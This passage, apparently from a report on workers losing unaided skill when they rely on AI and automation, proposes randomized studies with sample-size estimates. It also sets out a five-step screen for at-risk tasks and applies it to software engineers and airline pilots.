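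Researchers would separately randomize which teams get exercises to replace the practice they lose. If those teams kept their skill while others with the same checker did not, lost practice would be the likely cause of the decline. Equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning, so researchers would have to measure what people learned from the exercises.

A longer study could be a manageable size. In Gan and Gan's example, the loss after one period without practice is 0.37. Researchers comparing changes in two groups with the example's 200-case test would need roughly 150 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss. After four periods, the loss would be about 1.18, and about 15 people in each group would be enough. Real differences between people and teams would raise both group sizes.

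The clearest evidence against the mechanism would be a finding that people who do much less checking by hand keep their unaided skill. Gan and Gan say this would suggest that the assumed loss of skill is weak in that task. The finding would count only if the study were large and long enough to detect a loss. If unaided performance fell among people who practised as much as before, that would also count against lost practice as the cause and point to attention or effort instead.

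Other results would limit the danger without disproving the mechanism. If a modest amount of training preserved people's skill, employers could rely heavily on AI and still keep a reserve of people who can check its work. If people and the checker missed the same errors, it would be a mistake to add their evidence together as if it were independent, as the model does.

The design is less suited to detecting slow losses, because no team is left without the checker once group C gets it, and an employer who has seen it work may not want to withhold it from anyone for several years. The study would also cover only one task. To test an exposure index, researchers would have to repeat the unaided tests in many occupations with high, medium and low scores.

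### A stepwise screen

Until such studies exist, an employer or regulator could use exposure scores as the first step in a longer screen. The screen below is an untested illustration and applies to individual tasks, since people can lose one skill in a job and keep the rest.

1. **Exposure:** Could an available system do the task or a large part of it? This should include image recognition, autopilots and other automation as well as language models. If not, stop and ask again next year.
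2. **Delegation:** Do people actually hand the task over? Work records are better evidence here than an index. If people still do the task themselves, stop.
3. **Training value:** Does doing the task teach people to recognize errors in it, or keep them able to? If not, losing the practice does little harm, although people may still have too much output to check.
4. **Independent check:** If the system fails, can something else catch the errors, or can the work safely wait? A backup counts only if it stays available and makes different mistakes. If there is one, stop.
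5. **Protected practice:** Do people regularly do enough of the task unaided to keep their skill? If so, confirm it with a test. If not, put the task near the top of the list for testing and practice.

Here is how the screen might work for software engineers who repair faults and for airline pilots who navigate.

| Step | Software engineers: repairing faults | Airline pilots: navigating |
|---|---|---|
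| Exposure | High on most indices | None on the ILO index, but flight computers do it |
| Delegation | Nearly complete at OneUptime, much less at many other firms | Routine; only 2 of 16 tested pilots ever switched off all the automation to practise |
| Training value | Probably high, since the trial of programmers found the largest gap in debugging | Probably high, since navigating by hand means keeping track of position |
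| Independent check | Partial; automated tests catch some bugs, but rival AI services can fail together | Partial; a second pilot is present but may be just as out of practice |
| Protected practice | No general rule; some engineers practise by choice | The US recency rule counts takeoffs and landings, not navigation by hand |
| Result | Test engineers first where delegation is heavy | Test navigation without the flight computer |

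The pilots' case shows why the first step can't rely on a language-model index alone. A regulator who used only the ILO scores would have ruled out pilots and endoscopists immediately. Reactor operators would be ruled out too, since power plant operators score 0.28. But if the screen counted all automation, reactor operators would do much better than pilots at the last step because their practice rules are stricter.

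The screen's result for pilots agrees with the simulator experiment, but the screen's questions were written with that experiment's results already known, so the agreement is not evidence that the screen works. A real test would apply the screen to occupations nobody has studied yet and record the answers before testing how people in them perform without AI.

A screen with five steps can also miss many tasks that need attention. If each answer were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 59 percent of those tasks would pass all five steps (0.9⁵). Treating an unclear answer as a reason to continue would catch more of them but lead to some unnecessary tests.
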